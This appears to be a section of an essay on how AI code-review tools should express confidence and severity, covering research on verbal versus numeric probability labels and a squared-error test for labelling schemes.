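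Unlike a number alone, a range printed next to a word can also be mistaken for the analyst's margin of error. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, not the precision of this forecast. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend dropping the word and using the range to show how precise each estimate is. Budescu recommends keeping both, with the legend's range as a default that authors can narrow when the evidence is good enough. Readers did respond to the narrower range in the 2009 experiment, where their own ranges for "very likely" were about 11 points wide when the printed range was narrow and 23 when it was the IPCC's full range.

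### The case for words

Forecasters usually prefer words to numbers. According to Dhami, Canadian analysts said they avoided numbers because they found it hard to calculate one for a one-off event, worried that it would suggest false precision, and feared that others would use it to score their performance. Words are also easier and feel more natural.

False precision is a reasonable objection to "63%", but a much weaker one to "about 60%" or "50–70%". A vague word can instead make an estimate seem less precise than it is. Budescu and colleagues doubt that any of the IPCC's authors meant less than 70% by "very likely", yet many readers took it to mean less than that.

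Analysts who fear being scored have good reason to avoid numbers, but readers of AI critiques have good reason to want them, because numbers make the tool easier to evaluate. Ease is also a weaker reason to prefer words when the reviewer is an AI, since a model can write "60%" as easily as "likely", although the number may not match how often the model is right.

Resistance to numbers can also fade. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers out of ten beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts objected at first because the numbers looked like scientific measurements, but got used to them. The unit's head reported that people paid more attention to the judgements behind the estimates.

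Some organisations keep using words to help readers who struggle with numbers. Defining those words numerically doesn't spare these readers the difficulty, because people with weaker number skills agreed less with the legend in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. Mandel and Irwin still don't rule out words where ease matters more than clarity, and they accept that a legend could then help writers avoid the vaguest phrases. That only works if the legend leaves those phrases out, but the British one includes "realistic possibility".

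Numbers are also ambiguous, since "70%" can mean exactly, roughly, at least or at most 70%. But they are less ambiguous than a word that some readers take to mean 20% and others 80%.

### Translating one vocabulary into another

A legend relies on everyone adopting the same meanings. Karelitz and Budescu (2004) instead converted one person's words into another's in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*. In three studies, people judged the same events in both words and numbers, which showed how each person used their vocabulary. They tested several conversion methods, and all significantly reduced communication errors.

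The simplest kind of conversion Dhami describes matches phrases by rank. If the lowest phrase in the writer's vocabulary is "remote chance" and the lowest in the reader's is "very unlikely", the tool replaces the first with the second. Rank alone is less reliable when one person has four phrases and the other has twelve. Vocabularies vary a great deal, and in one study Dhami summarises, 119 CIA analysts used 170 different phrases between them.

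In *Inter-personal communication of precise and imprecise subjective probabilities*, Budescu and Karelitz (2003) extended the idea to people who prefer different formats, so that a tool could turn one person's word into a number or range for another.

An AI review tool could do this after a short questionnaire. Suppose that its "likely" objections are right 55% of the time, and that one programmer takes "likely" to mean 80% and "maybe" to mean 55%. The tool would show that programmer "maybe". A colleague who already reads "likely" as 55% would go on seeing "likely". (These numbers are invented.)

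Translating a tool's words for each reader can cause confusion when programmers discuss comments on a shared page. Two people looking at the same objection would see different words, and one might quote a word that the other can't find. Translation therefore suits a private review better than a public pull request. It also requires measuring how often the tool's own words are right, and the tool could print that number instead.

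### Who loses credibility after an apparent error

In early experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, people judged forecasters who had called an event improbable before it happened. They found a forecaster more credible if the forecast had been a number, such as 20%, than if it had been "unlikely". This gives toolmakers some reason to doubt that a precise number will look worse than a vague word when an objection turns out to be wrong.

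Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, suspected that this was only part of the pattern, because the forecasts in those experiments had always looked wrong. They ran two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, in which a financial adviser predicted whether a share would rise substantially. Participants imagined acting on the forecast and then learned what had happened.

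| Forecast | What the share did | More credible adviser |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or about a 20% or 25% chance | Rose | The one who used a number (d = 0.96 and 0.80) |
| "Unlikely", or about a 20% or 25% chance | Fell | The one who used a word (d = 0.80 and 0.46) |
| "Likely", or about a 70% or 75% chance | Rose or fell | No clear difference |

Collins and Mandel attribute this to the direction of the phrases. "Unlikely to rise" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit if the share falls and the blame if it rises. "A 20% chance of rising" is less clearly advice for or against buying. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy, so the choice between them makes little difference.

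Most AI objections point towards a fault, and when one seems wrong, it is usually a false alarm. The closest match is the adviser who said a share was "likely" to rise before it fell, so replacing "likely" with "70%" probably wouldn't protect or harm a tool's reputation. The results for "unlikely" are more relevant when a tool reassures a programmer that a problem is "unlikely" and it then occurs. Neither case covers "possibly", which points towards a fault but conveys a fairly low probability.

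The participants judged the adviser on one forecast, which is too few to show whether "70%" was right. A tool that displays its record over many objections gives users a better reason to keep or withdraw their trust than either format does.

### What a number cannot repair

Adding a number to a label corrects how people read it only if the number is accurate and people know what it measures. AI models are often badly calibrated, and users disagree about what a tool's "confidence" refers to. If a tool prints "90%" on objections that are right 55% of the time, readers who understand the number correctly may still trust the objections too much.

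A number can't make a vague claim precise, so Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event before giving it a probability. Their participants assigned higher probabilities to "likely" when it described the "most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days" than a 4-metre rise in sea level, although other differences between the sentences could explain this.

Here is an invented objection in two versions. A bare label might be:

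> Likely bug. High.

A fuller one might be:

> This code likely has a bug that charges some customers twice (55% chance). Of the last 200 objections to this project labeled "likely", 110 were right. If the bug is real and nobody fixes it, refunds and repairs would take about 20 hours.

The first sentence of the fuller version specifies that the confidence is the chance that a particular fault exists. The second gives the validity rate and the number of cases behind it, so the reader can see that the 55% comes from past cases and isn't just the model's rating of itself. The third replaces "High" with a consequence, so the reader can work out that ignoring the objection carries an expected loss of 0.55 × 20 = 11 hours, which easily justifies a 1-hour check.

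The fuller version takes longer to read, and programmers are less likely to act on long comments. A tool could keep it short by printing "55% (110 of 200)" and one line about the consequence. The validity rate is also an average over many objections. If the AI reviewer has run a test that fails, this objection deserves more trust than the other 199, so the tool should show the evidence alongside the rate.

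No published experiment seems to have compared these two versions. The research on brackets suggests that the number would help readers agree on the probability, but it is a guess that stating the referent and the consequence would also help.

### A test for a labelling scheme

A team can measure how far a confidence word misleads its readers. For each word, it needs two things:

1. The validity rate, p, from a random sample of objections that experts have checked.
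2. The numeric readings, R, of a sample of users.

The average squared error of the readings then splits into two parts. Let m be the mean of R. Any reader's error is

R − p = (R − m) + (m − p)

Squaring this and averaging over readers removes the cross term, because R − m averages zero. What remains is

mean of (R − p)² = (m − p)² + variance of R

The first part is large when readers' interpretations are too high or too low on average, and the second is large when readers disagree with one another.

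In an invented example, the intended probability p is 0.55, and readings of "likely" have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The squared gap between the mean and p is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the variance is the same, so the mean squared error is 0.045. Its square root, about 0.21, is the typical size of an error. Half the mean squared error comes from the shared misreading and half from disagreement among readers.

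The squared error splits the same way when readings are compared with what a sender meant, with the intended probability in place of p. In Collins and Mandel's second experiment, people's numerical estimates of what the adviser meant by "likely" had a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If the adviser had meant 75%, the figure that other participants saw, the squared gap between the mean estimate and the intended probability would be about 0.014 and the variance 0.039. Moving the mean estimate to 75% without reducing the variance would then remove only about a quarter of the squared error.

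Each remedy acts differently on the two parts.

| Remedy | Squared gap, (m − p)² | Variance of R |
|---|---|---|
| Use the word only for objections that are right as often as the average reader expects | Can remove it | Leaves it |
| Put a legend behind a link | Reduces it slightly | Reduces it slightly |
| Print an accurate number beside the word | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Translate the word for each reader | Reduces it | Reduces lasting differences between readers |

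In the invented example, the first remedy is to save "likely" for objections that are right 70% of the time, which would remove the gap and reduce the error from 0.045 to 0.0225. If printing "55%" brought the mean reading to 0.58 and the standard deviation to 0.08, the error would fall to 0.0009 + 0.0064 = 0.0073.

An inaccurate number can do more harm than a vague word. If the tool printed "90%" and everyone believed it, the variance would be zero, but the squared gap would be 0.35² = 0.1225, nearly three times the original error. A test that measured only agreement among readers would give this a perfect score. Correcting the model's calibration would reduce the gap, as long as readers saw the corrected number.

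Small samples make the gap look bigger than it is. With 20 checked objections, chance adds an average of 0.55 × 0.45 / 20 ≈ 0.012 to the squared gap, more than half of the 0.0225 in the example. With 200, it adds only about 0.001. The team can subtract the amount for its sample size from the squared gap, along with the variance of R divided by the number of readers.

Three additions would make the test more useful. Asking some people again a few weeks later would separate lasting differences between readers, the only kind translation can address, from inconsistency within each reader. Asking how many of 100 such objections they expect to be right would show whether they already discount the tool's words. Recording whether they check an objection would show which misreadings change a decision. For example, reading 55% as 70% does no harm if any objection with more than a 10% chance of being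 right is worth checking.

Objections labeled with different words also need to be valid at different rates. Otherwise, readers could interpret every word correctly and still not know which objections to check first.

Severity words need a similar test, using losses instead of probabilities. Experts estimate how many hours would be lost to each real fault with a given label if nobody fixed it, and readers estimate the same from the label alone. Because losses can range from minutes to months, it makes sense to compare the logarithms of these estimates, so that mistaking 10 hours for 100 counts as much as mistaking 100 for 1,000.

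This adds a third part to the error. A validity rate belongs to the whole group of objections, but each fault has its own loss. If ℓ is the logarithm of the actual loss and S is the logarithm of a reader's estimate, and readers see only the label, then

mean of (S − ℓ)² = (mean S − mean ℓ)² + variance of S + variance of ℓ

Suppose that faults marked "High" have a mean ℓ of 1 (10 hours) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that readers' estimates have a mean of 2 (100 hours) with a standard deviation of 0.4. These invented figures give 1 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 1.41. A definition such as "about 10 hours' work" could reduce the first two terms, which come from the gap between the means and the spread of readers' estimates. The third term comes from the spread among the faults themselves, and only narrower severity levels or a separate estimate for each fault could reduce it.

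The experts' estimates are the weak point. The team may be able to partly check them against bugs that reached users before being fixed, if it recorded the hours lost to them. The team should also test confidence and severity words together by showing "possibly" next to "Critical" to some readers and next to "Nit" to others. If the two groups read "possibly" differently, a single value of R for that word won't be enough.
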